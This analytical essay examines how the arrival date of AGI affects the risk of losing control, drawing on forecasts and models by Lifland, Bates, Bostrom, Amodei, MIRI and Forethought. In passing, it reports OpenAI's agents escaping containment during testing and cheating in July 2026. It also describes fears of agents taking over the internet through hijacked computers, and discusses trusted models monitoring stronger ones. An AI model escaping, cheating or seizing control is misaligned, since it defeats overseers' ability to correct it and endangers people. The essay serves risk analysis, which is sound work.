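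That 50% is not quite the chance of catastrophe before 2040, because a catastrophe might come years after AGI. Lifland said in the replies that he was not confident the first misaligned AGI would be powerful enough to cause one. The event he forecast is also narrower than loss of control. He didn't define AGI in the post, and he left out catastrophes from AI short of AGI.

### How steeply the risk falls

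Others who answered Lifland's questions include Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, both mentioned earlier, and Quintin Pope, an AI researcher known for his optimism about alignment. Their conditional risks fall at very different rates, and applying the same two sets of weights to their answers shows how much this matters.

| Forecaster | Risk if AGI arrives 2025–2030 | Risk if after 2060 | Total, Lifland's weights | Total, illustrative weights |
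|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | 6% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Lifland | 60% | 45% | 50% | 57% |
| Greenblatt | 53% | 28% | 35% | 46% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 50% | 61% | 80% |

These totals use Lifland's weights, not each person's own. Kokotajlo already expected AGI much sooner, so his real total in 2022 would have been higher than 61%. But the change in each row shows how much the same timeline update should affect people with different views. Kokotajlo's total rises by about 20 points and Pope's by one, and each change is consistent with that person's views.

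Metaculus later turned the thread into a question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). The community's forecasts of that risk appear to be 50% for arrival before 2025 and for 2025–2030, then 28%, 16% and 15% for the later periods. They fall much more steeply than Lifland's, and the same change of weights raises the total risk from 22% to 39%. These numbers deserve less trust than Metaculus forecasts of ordinary events, because the question closes in 2125 and a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction is unlikely to receive credit for it.

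### Late arrival is not the same as delay

A lower risk estimate for later arrival does not imply that delaying AGI would reduce the risk by the same amount. Kokotajlo explained why in a comment on Lifland's post, after noticing that his own estimates for late arrival were higher than he had expected.

He thought AGI would probably come soon. When he supposed that it arrived in 2042 instead, he had to imagine why it had taken so long. AI might be harder to build than he thought, or a frightening accident in 2025 might have led to a 15-year ban that lasted until North Korea built AGI anyway. In the second case, building AI would be cheaper by then and progress after AGI would be faster, so he expected more danger than if AI had just been harder to build.

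His 50% for late arrival is therefore an average over several different histories. It is a poor guide to what would happen if governments deliberately slowed AI down, whether they used the time well or handled the slowdown badly. A forecaster interested in one of those cases has to estimate the risk under that particular kind of delay.

This also casts some doubt on the reweighting in the tables above, which keeps the conditional risks fixed, because the evidence that moves a timeline may change those risks too. In November 2026, forecasters moved their dates because METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. If AGI arrives in 2028 because AI systems did much of the work, it could be more or less dangerous than the 2028 AGI that people pictured in 2022, when they had other routes in mind. The reweighting is still useful for showing the effect of the dates alone.

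### Two clocks

The conditional risks so far are all direct judgements. Another approach is to derive them from the date when AI reaches a dangerous capability and the date when people have adequate control over AI with that capability. If the capability comes first, people are exposed until they have that control.

The simplest version assumes that the two times are independent and follow exponential distributions. This means that as long as a clock has not rung, it is equally likely to ring in any given month. Let a be the median time until the capability arrives and b the median time until control is adequate. The corresponding rates are λ = ln 2 / a and μ = ln 2 / b. To find the chance that capability comes first, multiply the chance that it arrives at a particular moment by the chance that control has not arrived yet, and add this up over all moments:

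P(capability first) = ∫ λe^(−λt) × e^(−μt) dt = λ / (λ + μ) = b / (a + b)

If the median is 5 years for capability and 10 for control, the probability that capability comes first is 10/15, or 2/3. Halving both medians, to 2.5 and 5 years, leaves it at 5/7.5, or 2/3. Halving only the capability median raises it to 10/12.5, or 4/5, while halving only the control median lowers it to 1/2.

In this model, an earlier capability date changes the risk estimate only if it is earlier relative to control. A forecaster who hears that AI is speeding up research therefore needs to know whether it is speeding up work on safeguards to the same degree. If it is, she can make her timeline much shorter without changing her estimate of the chance that capability comes first.

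Deadlines have the same effect here as before. If the median arrival time is 5 years for capability and 10 years for control, there is a 43% chance that capability arrives within five years and before control. Halving both medians raises this chance to 58%, although the chance of capability coming first at any time is still 2/3.

The model can also be used to calculate the conditional risk in the formula. If the median time to achieve adequate control is 10 years, the chance that control is still inadequate when the capability arrives is 71% for arrival in year 5, 50% for year 10 and 25% for year 20. Multiplying each figure by the chance that people lose control when their safeguards are inadequate gives a conditional risk that is lower for later arrival dates.

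That last multiplication matters because capability coming first is not itself a loss of control. If people have roughly a 2% chance per year of losing control during the exposed period, the overall risk is about 15% with medians of 5 and 10 years. Halving both medians cuts it to about 8%, because the exposed period is half as long. But if everything happens twice as fast, the yearly chance of losing control may double too, which would bring the risk back to about 15%. The model doesn't determine which of these is more realistic, and I don't think the answer is obvious.

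The exponential assumption serves mainly to keep the arithmetic simple. It implies that ten years of safeguards research without a solution bring one no closer, which is hard to believe. Using a single date for when control becomes adequate is also crude, because control can be adequate for one use but not another, and can be lost again.

### Estimates of which comes first

Apart Research, an AI safety group, made a calculation of this kind in *Safety timelines* (2022). Fourteen people at a London meeting drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard. When they went on to draw timelines for solving alignment, very few had thought about it, and the estimates of those few ended in 2037. Apart used 2037 as the median date for solving alignment, with a standard deviation of 10 years. It then compared random draws from that distribution with draws from a Metaculus forecast for "weak" AGI, which has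 a lower bar than full AGI. Alignment came first 58.73% of the time.

Apart said that it chose the alignment distribution only for illustration, and the two decimal places in the result don't indicate real precision. A result above 50% also requires AGI dates that mostly fall after 2037. At one point in 2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was September 2027. If weak AGI arrived then and the alignment distribution stayed the same, alignment would come first only about 18% of the time.

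Metaculus has also asked about the order directly. In *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?*, 212 forecasters gave a median probability of 1% and a mean of 4.5%. An earlier Metaculus essay, *AI safety and timelines*, reported a 10% chance of a solution before the first AGI. Solutions to the control problem here include alignment and other methods, such as restricting what an AI can do.

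The 1% doesn't mean a 99% chance of disaster, because weak AGI may not be capable enough to take control, and people can have adequate safeguards for a particular system without having solved the control problem in general. Much of the gap between 59% and 1% probably comes from differences in what each group counted as a solution.

### "The Race to the End of Humanity"

The most developed model of this kind appears in "The Race to the End of Humanity", Alex Bates's entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Bates had examined uncertainty about the inputs to risk models in a companion piece, "Dissolving AI Risk", and here he turned to the models' structure. He started from Joseph Carlsmith's model, which multiplies the probabilities of successive steps toward catastrophe, and objected that it ignores when each step happens.

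Bates compared the problem to a race between out-of-control AI, alignment and unrelated catastrophes such as nuclear war, where whichever comes first determines the outcome. He took probabilities and dates from his own 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, required AI to arrive before 2070, and simulated the race thousands of times. The respondents' median date for alignment was 2060, slightly later than their median for catastrophe, which was between 2054 and 2057. But the dates are so uncertain that alignment still came first in many of the simulations.

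Allowing for this reduced the estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%, or by about a third. Moving the assumed invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the estimated risk.

Part of the reduction does not make the world safer because, as Bates acknowledged, much of the probability moved to other disasters that happened before AI could cause one. For example, a nuclear war in 2040 would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe in 2055.

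The part of Bates' reduction that comes from alignment may involve double counting. His respondents estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI is invented, and many of them had probably already allowed for the possibility that someone solves alignment in time. Apart Research made a similar point about published risk estimates, many of which implicitly take safety work into account. Suppose a respondent thinks the risk would be 15% without alignment and that there is a one-in-three chance of alignment coming first. She answers 10%, but a model that then removes another third for alignment gets 6.7%. Bates could have avoided this by asking for the risk if nobody solves alignment. Without that question, it is hard to say how much of his reduction is real.

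He also assumed that alignment arrives in a single step, after which the risk from out-of-control AI is zero. He admitted that this was probably unrealistic and perhaps too strict a definition. The assumption also leaves out the possibility that one company finds a solution and a competitor doesn't use it.

The estimate also depends on whether alignment research can proceed at its own pace before AI is invented. A commenter on the *AI risk microdynamics survey*, which appears to be the survey behind the essay, argued that it can't, because experimenting on AI systems greatly speeds up the work. If so, a 46-year delay in inventing AI would produce much less progress on alignment than the model implies, and the estimate that it would halve the risk is too optimistic.

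Bates acknowledged most of these limits, including ambiguous questions in the survey, and presented the numbers mainly to show that a model's structure matters. He seems right about that. He also found that allowing for the order of events makes much less difference when AI catastrophe is close, because alignment then has little time to be achieved first. His one-third reduction would therefore mostly not apply for forecasters who now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless they also expect adequate control far sooner than his respondents did.

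## The argument that earlier arrival raises the risk

Many people who worry about short timelines reason that the sooner a dangerous capability arrives, the less time there will be to prepare for it. This argument concerns the conditional risk itself, so it applies even to forecasts with no deadline.

The argument has four premises:

- Adequate control of very capable AI requires technical and institutional work that nobody has finished.
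- That work takes calendar time.
- AI companies will go on to reach the milestone whether or not the work is done.
- If the milestone came later, people would spend at least some of the extra time on this work.

If all of this is true, people will have done less of the work when the milestone comes early, so they will be more likely to lose control. How much more likely depends on how much a year of work lowers the risk. Nobody has measured that, and guesses differ widely.

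Someone can also reject the argument's first premise by holding that AI will be controllable without much extra work. Quintin Pope's estimates would fit that view, since they barely change with the arrival date.

### One point a year

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that we should expect safety to lag behind capability, because building a safe superintelligence requires solving two problems, how to build it and how to align it, while building an unsafe one requires solving only the first. The paper compares this with nuclear fusion, which was used in hydrogen bombs in the 1950s but still doesn't supply electricity. The comparison is only suggestive, since fusion power doesn't make hydrogen bombs safer.

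The paper estimates that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This figure lies between the paper's guess of 90% or more for a world with no alignment research and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which assumes that people make a serious effort. The paper then estimates that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. At that rate, the risk would be 42% if superintelligence arrived in 2030 and 22% in 2050.

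Progress might slow down as researchers use up the easy problems, or speed up as more people join and it becomes clearer what kind of AI will be dangerous. The paper offers a guess that these effects roughly cancel out, and adds that even uneven progress will have a linear average rate. That defence doesn't work because any uneven path has an average, and the average doesn't show how much progress the next year would bring, which anyone considering a delay needs to know.

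A delay also leaves people exposed to other disasters that an aligned superintelligence might prevent. Some of these are "state risks", which build up as long as people remain in a vulnerable situation. Using Ord's estimates, the paper finds that nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and similar threats add about 0.003% risk a year. A year of alignment research would remove about 300 times as much risk.

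Other dangers are "step risks", which come with a particular event, such as the invention of a new weapon. The paper estimates the risk from engineered pandemics and other future technologies at about 8% over the century. It describes this as the strongest reason to hurry, because superintelligence might arrive in time to help, but argues that an extra year of delay might still lower the total risk. Its figures support that fairly clearly. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while a year of research lowers the risk by one point. Hurrying would lower the total risk only if nearly all of the 8% fell within about eight years.

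### What Amodei expects from a year or two

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appears to think an extra year would lower the risk by far more than one percentage point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to advance alignment. He didn't say what he thinks the risk is now or what it would fall to.

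He doesn't think a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved the same. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

In April 2025 Amodei had already warned that AI was further ahead than interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and that interpretability research had to move fast. By September 2026 he also wanted to slow the development of AI capabilities, because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents no better aligned than OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

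NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* (2026) lists four things he would use the time for:

- better operations, including monitoring and the isolation of test environments
- alignment research
- interpretability
- testing and evaluation

Better operations could plausibly help within a year. In July, OpenAI's staff already had alerts about their agents but misjudged those alerts, and a company can fix that kind of mistake without a scientific discovery. The results of a year of alignment research are much harder to predict.

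In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and that the right choices could make it very small. In his account, extra time helps only by giving people room to make those choices. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

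Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied the next day that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe that people are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. Some of this disagreement is about how far the risk should be reduced. A year or two of slowdown might cut a 40% risk to 20%, which would be a great reduction but would leave the risk far from very small.

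How much earlier arrival raises the risk also depends on what kind of work remains. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that Amodei's position requires operational excellence and moderate caution to be enough. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. If the same were true of superintelligence, an extra year or two could make a large difference. But if aligning it requires a discovery nobody has made yet, there is little basis for saying how long that would take.

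### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models how long people should wait if research keeps lowering the risk. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can have a dangerous operation now, or wait for a better surgeon and perhaps die in the meantime.

In the model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. A successful launch brings medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which raises life expectancy to about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure and the only options are launching now or never, launching gives people more expected years of life when:

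(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. But people may be able to wait, and safety research then lowers the risk. Let P₀ be the risk of launching today and g the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year. The risk of launching after t years is:

P(t) = P₀ × (1 − g)^t

In one of Bostrom's cases, the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 10% of what remains. The best time to launch is then after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

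At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by roughly two more percentage points. But 2.5% of people die each year in the model, and about four in five of them would have survived the launch, so waiting another year also reduces people's chance of survival by about two points. Delay therefore improves their overall chance of survival only until that point.

Delaying the launch by 9.4 years raises the chance that a person alive today reaches the long life from 50% to about 64%. She has a 79% chance of living to see the launch, which then has an 81% chance of succeeding.

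In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait before launch shifts by a few years depending on what people value. In this case, it grows to 11.3 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, then drops to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now.

Bostrom therefore accepts that an earlier launch is riskier. He often favours launching fairly soon anyway, because he counts ordinary deaths during a delay against waiting. With the 2022 paper's numbers, a year of research lowers the risk from 50% to 49%. During that year 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived the launch, so the delay loses 1.25% of people to gain one percentage point of safety. By Bostrom's method, launching at once would therefore be better. The 2022 paper favours waiting because it counts only existential catastrophes.

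Bostrom's result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would fall from 97% to 33%. He also deliberately considers only people who are already alive, and says that deciding on the best timeline overall would require other considerations too.

### Research that needs the real system

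If researchers can do the most useful safety work only on systems close to the dangerous level, the years before such systems exist add little to safety, and losing some of those years matters less. Amodei's remark about bacteria implies something like this.

A fuller version of Bostrom's model allows for safety research to speed up once AGI exists. Before then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterward, they can examine the actual system and use it to help with their work. He expects this to bring a "safety windfall" before progress slows again.

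In one scenario, research removes risk at a rate of 5% a year for the five years before AGI. The rate then rises to 70% a year for about four months and falls to 25% a year for the year after that. With an initial risk of 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists. The table applies these rates to AGI arriving in five years and to AGI arriving now.

| | Risk if launched on arrival | Risk after a 1.3-year pause |
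|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives now | 50% | 26% |
| AGI arrives in five years | 39% | 20% |

If AGI arrives five years sooner, that adds 11 points to the risk if nobody pauses and six if they do, so the objection weakens the argument without defeating it. But pausing affects the risk more than the arrival date does. Getting AGI today and pausing would be less risky than getting it in five years and launching it immediately.

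These rates are Bostrom's assumptions, and the strength of Amodei's claim depends heavily on which one is used. If the risk starts at 50%, two extra years would lower it to 48% at the 2022 paper's pace and to about 41% at 10% a year. The reduction is clearly great only if those two years come right after AGI arrives, when, with the windfall, they would lower the risk to about 25%.

The windfall also requires researchers to keep the system contained while they study it, and they may fail. OpenAI's agents escaped in July while the company was testing them.

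Some people want a longer delay at the same stage. A commenter on *The Checklist*, a post about what succeeding at AI safety would involve, doubted that there were many plausible ways to solve alignment perfectly, and suggested perhaps at least five years between AI that transforms the economy and AI that is wildly superhuman.

### AI that does safety research

AI might also do much of the safety research itself. If it speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, an early milestone need not mean less preparation, as in the two-clock model.

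AI companies are counting on this to some extent. The critical essay *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* describes Anthropic's plan as racing to roughly human-level AI that helps with alignment research, then perhaps slowing down briefly once the United States has a secure lead over China.

AI may help more with capability research than with safety research. Capability research often ends in a score, such as the share of programming tasks that a model completes. It is harder to score whether a model has harmful goals that it would hide. An AI doing safety research that was as willing to cheat as OpenAI's agents were in July could produce results that look good but mean little. People would have to spend time checking them.

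Lifland says he already accounted for AI's help when he concluded that many years are needed, and he calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous". He may be underestimating how much AI can contribute, but anyone who relies on that contribution needs evidence that AI can help with the hardest parts of alignment as well as the parts that are easy to grade.

Institutions are harder still to speed up. A government can't pass a law or negotiate a treaty ten times faster by running more copies of a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compared the pace of politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Preparing institutions would take time even if technical research became very fast.

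Developers can try to give safety research a head start. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a critical blog post, notes that alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies. This won't always be obvious, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either safety or capabilities research.

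Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once AI is improving itself, a dangerous level might be six generations away. The waits would then total 84 days, and even that overstates the delay, because Anthropic's staff and its older models can continue capability research during the waits.

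### Whether companies would wait and use the time

The premise that capabilities will advance whether or not safeguards are ready is a prediction about what companies and governments will do, and they could make it false. Amodei has proposed legislation that would let regulators block a model above a capability threshold if it lacks matching safeguards. If every country enforced such a law well, nobody could reach the milestone before the safeguards were ready, so an early date would no longer mean that people were unprepared. No such law exists, so the premise mostly holds for now.

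Some companies have held back voluntarily. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The company also moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to alignment and security, and says it fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

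Those are sensible uses of the time, but six weeks is much shorter than the year or two Amodei was talking about. Tech Trenches also points out that outsiders can't confirm the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. The blog still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic described one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing models, including two on 9 November.

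A company that slows down alone may not delay the milestone. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) describes a model of a two-player race in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to catch up. The leader might gain time for its own safety work while its rival reaches the milestone on the original date. Amodei proposes that companies and eventually governments coordinate, with outside evaluators checking compliance. According to the article, however, a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators working inside the companies would help tell the two apart, but only where governments or companies let them in.

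The people who decide when to deploy AGI may also want less delay than everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even larger risks than humanity as a whole. Given extra time, such an actor might stop improving safety once the risk was acceptable to them.

Even without a race, later arrival might not bring proportionately more safety work. Anthropic moved those employees after a summer of faster progress and an alarming incident. If AI had advanced more slowly, the company would have had more time but perhaps less reason to act. Researchers already working on alignment would presumably have continued, so the extra years would probably still have helped.

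The argument depends most on the premise that people would use extra time well. Even if control requires a lot of slow work and capability advances regardless, a later milestone would be no safer if people did nothing useful with the additional years. In Bostrom's scenario, AGI that arrives five years earlier adds 11 points of risk if nobody pauses, but only because he assumes that researchers would have made steady progress in those five years. A forecaster who raises her conditional risk because her timeline has shortened should therefore be able to say what work she thinks people would have done in the lost years.

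## The arguments that the date matters little or that earlier is safer

Some people who fear losing control of AI expect superintelligence to be about as deadly in 2040 as in 2028, and others think an early start is safer.

### A known outcome with an unknown date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

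*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't predict when anyone will build superhuman AI. According to Adler's review, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the date a "hard call" because small changes in the world could alter it drastically. They consider the outcome, human extinction, an easy call, much as one can predict that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water without predicting how each molecule will move.

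On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have known that the first one would be ready to test in six years. The page also lists forecasts of AI that proved too cautious. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* predicts that the date of superintelligence will stay uncertain until it is imminent or has already passed. If so, a government that waits for a reliable date will act too late.

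Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, expect a bad outcome because training automatically sets as many as trillions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else, leaving no chance to correct the mistake.

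None of these reasons depends on the year, so if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building superintelligence with today's methods would be about as dangerous in 2038 as in 2028.

Clara Collier, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that the book has to show that current methods will fail, not only that they might. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she says she would agree that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but she does not accept that this outcome is certain.

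Defenders of the book often reply that certainty isn't needed. *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence would end well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. Scher and colleagues also consider 10% unacceptable. A risk of that size may be a good reason to stop, but unlike certain ruin, it doesn't support ignoring the date. Someone who puts the risk at 50% is probably unsure how hard alignment is. If it is moderately hard, a few extra years could determine whether people solve it in time.

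The other main dispute is whether people can learn from failures along the way. When OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026, everyone survived, and people could study what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the first system able to take over must be safe on the first try, however much practice people have had with weaker systems. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where people could not recover from a mistake. Nobody has a system that capable to study, so nobody can yet show whether the lessons from weaker systems apply to it.

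### How long a delay would help

In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares think people would probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that with 300 years and no retries, researchers would very likely settle on a wrong answer. They do not name a number of years that would make superintelligence safe.

Being able to retry could matter more than having extra years. Suppose researchers become confident in an approach that really has a 10% chance of working. If they could survive failure and make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Extra years without retries help only by raising the initial 10%, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that more theory would raise it enough.

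*Can a monitoring regime last forever?* is more hopeful about smarter researchers. It proposes banning frontier AI development until biotechnology can greatly increase human intelligence, which would probably take several decades. Future researchers might then get alignment right on the first try. The ban could not last forever, because somebody would eventually find a much cheaper way to build AI or a way around the ban.

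The date matters to Yudkowsky and Soares if it is delayed by decades and people use the time to produce far more intelligent researchers. They would presumably worry much less about a superintelligence built by such researchers in 2080 than about one built with today's methods in 2035.

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about shorter delays. They think a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough, and they want an agreement that could last for decades. Their suggested conditions for ending it include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems and an established consensus that its methods work. If five years can help that much, it is hard to argue that the date makes no difference.

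During a long halt, safety researchers would also lack more capable AI systems to study or to help with their work. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback because they doubt early AGIs would be both able to solve alignment and trustworthy enough to be given the job.

### Less spare computing power

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. Takeoff is the period after AGI arrives, when AI may become much more capable. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"* quotes a passage in which OpenAI said that many of its staff considered short timelines with a slow takeoff "the safest quadrant" of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff.

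One argument for preferring an early start is that AI developers may find it easier to coordinate, presumably because fewer of them are close to AGI. Another is that there would be less of a "compute overhang", which is existing computing power that a newly invented AI could use at once.

Suppose the first AGI needs a million of the best chips to run one copy, and the world has 15 million. People could run at most 15 copies until they built more chips. If the same AGI arrived three years later, and the number of chips had tripled each year, people could run about 400 copies on the first day. Those copies could speed up AI research much more than 15 could, which would leave people less time to react.

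Hadshar and Lintz add in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so a slower takeoff could be worth losing some years now. They also note that a ban on large training runs would increase the overhang, because chips would keep accumulating during the ban and someone could use them all at once when it ended.

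This is a problem for the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, which would limit training and track chips but would let existing chips remain in use and would not end chip production. They acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly. To prevent this, they rely on strong verification and enforcement, and on limits on research, because better algorithms would let people do more with the same chips.

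Commenters on the LessWrong post disputed several parts of OpenAI's argument. One pointed out that if AGI came very soon, companies would still have plenty of room to buy more chips, so the overhang might already be large. Another accepted that short timelines could help with coordination, but thought releasing ChatGPT had shortened timelines and worsened the race between companies.

### Chips and the pace of progress since 2023

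Computing power has grown a great deal since OpenAI made this argument. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI's own computing power rose about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

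The capacity added each quarter is still growing fast, though more slowly than in the rush that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Most of these chips are probably in use, so they aren't strictly spare. But a company could switch chips from answering customers' questions to running automated researchers. It might also be able to buy or rent more, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading companies. People could therefore redirect far more computing power after a breakthrough than they could have in 2023.

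OpenAI's argument for an early start is therefore much weaker now. Whatever advantage 2023 had in this respect is gone, partly because OpenAI expanded its own computing power. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* discusses a similar criticism of Altman's plans to fund chip manufacturing. The chip argument still gives a reason to prefer 2027 to 2030, since there will presumably be more chips in 2030, but only if the number of chips limits the speed of takeoff.

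Faster software progress could outweigh any safety advantage of an earlier date. METR's November report on Anthropic suggests that AGI might arrive early because AI was already improving AI. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note by the research organisation Forethought, says takeoff would probably be faster if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if this happens in 2035 or 2045. The early takeoff would probably come mainly from software improvements, which can happen much faster than building chip factories.

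Forethought and OpenAI could both be right, even though their views seem to conflict, because they are partly answering different questions. If AGI is late because AI is hard to improve, that difficulty should slow takeoff too. But if AGI is late because governments stopped research for ten years while factories kept making chips, takeoff could be faster than it would have been without the pause. A forecaster therefore needs to know why AGI was late before deciding what its date implies about takeoff.

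The speed of takeoff is very uncertain under either explanation. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls how fast AI would improve itself one of the biggest gaps in his model, and he doubts that anyone else knows. Even if OpenAI is right that a slow takeoff is safer, starting early may not be a reliable way to get one.

Forethought finds one argument that earlier might be safer more convincing than the others. Current models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and gain a deep understanding of human values, which may make it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. AI built later might be trained differently, for example by learning from scratch to win strategy games, and might be harder to align. Forethought still thinks the risk of takeover is probably lower if AI research is automated later.

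### Political will and lead time

The date might also matter less than how hard people try to keep control and how much time they have once AI becomes dangerous, neither of which a capability timeline shows.

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how much time different levels of cooperation could gain. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but the pause wasn't enforced elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A longer halt would need to cover every country. These estimates cover only the time others would need to reach the current frontier, and nobody knows how much longer they would need to reach superintelligence.

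The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario "Plan A" explores a more cooperative future. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it, a wise American president proposes joint regulation of AI to China, and China accepts. The project assumed the president would be wise but tried to make China's response realistic. China has its own fears about AI, and an enforced tie would suit it because it is losing the race. Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement depends on making cheating impossible.

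Takeoff speed affects how much people can do with any lead they have. Forethought thinks the most promising ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted models to watch and constrain stronger ones. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, the trusted model may still understand what the new one is doing. After a sudden jump in capability, the trusted model may miss the most dangerous behaviour, and people would have less time to respond to a warning.

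Effort may depend on the date, which is the main difficulty with treating the two separately. A treaty takes time to negotiate, and governments may not take the danger seriously until they have seen more of it. In its 2027 scenario, Forethought expects no binding international agreement on AI of this kind and no major US government investment in AI safety research.

For example, suppose the risk of takeover is 20% with a strong agreement and 50% without one, whatever the year. If the chance of such an agreement is 10% by 2027 and 40% by 2035, the overall risk is 47% for arrival in 2027 and 38% for arrival in 2035. The later date lowers the risk by nine points only because it makes an agreement more likely. If an agreement were signed in time for arrival in 2027, the risk would be 20%, compared with 50% for arrival in 2035 without one.

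These percentages are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to real forecasts. A forecaster who thinks effort is what matters should say what effort she expects at each date. Otherwise, she can't tell whether an earlier timeline should change her estimate.

### Power through deployment

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more optimistic reason to give the date less weight. They argue that a capable AI gains power only through deployment, which people can govern. An AI that could run a bank has no power over one until somebody gives it access to the accounts. If banks, hospitals and governments grant such access slowly and can withdraw it, an AI could reach a capability milestone years before it had much influence.

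Control depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. People can therefore act on the risk without knowing when any milestone will arrive, for example by requiring human approval for important actions or making companies liable for accidents.

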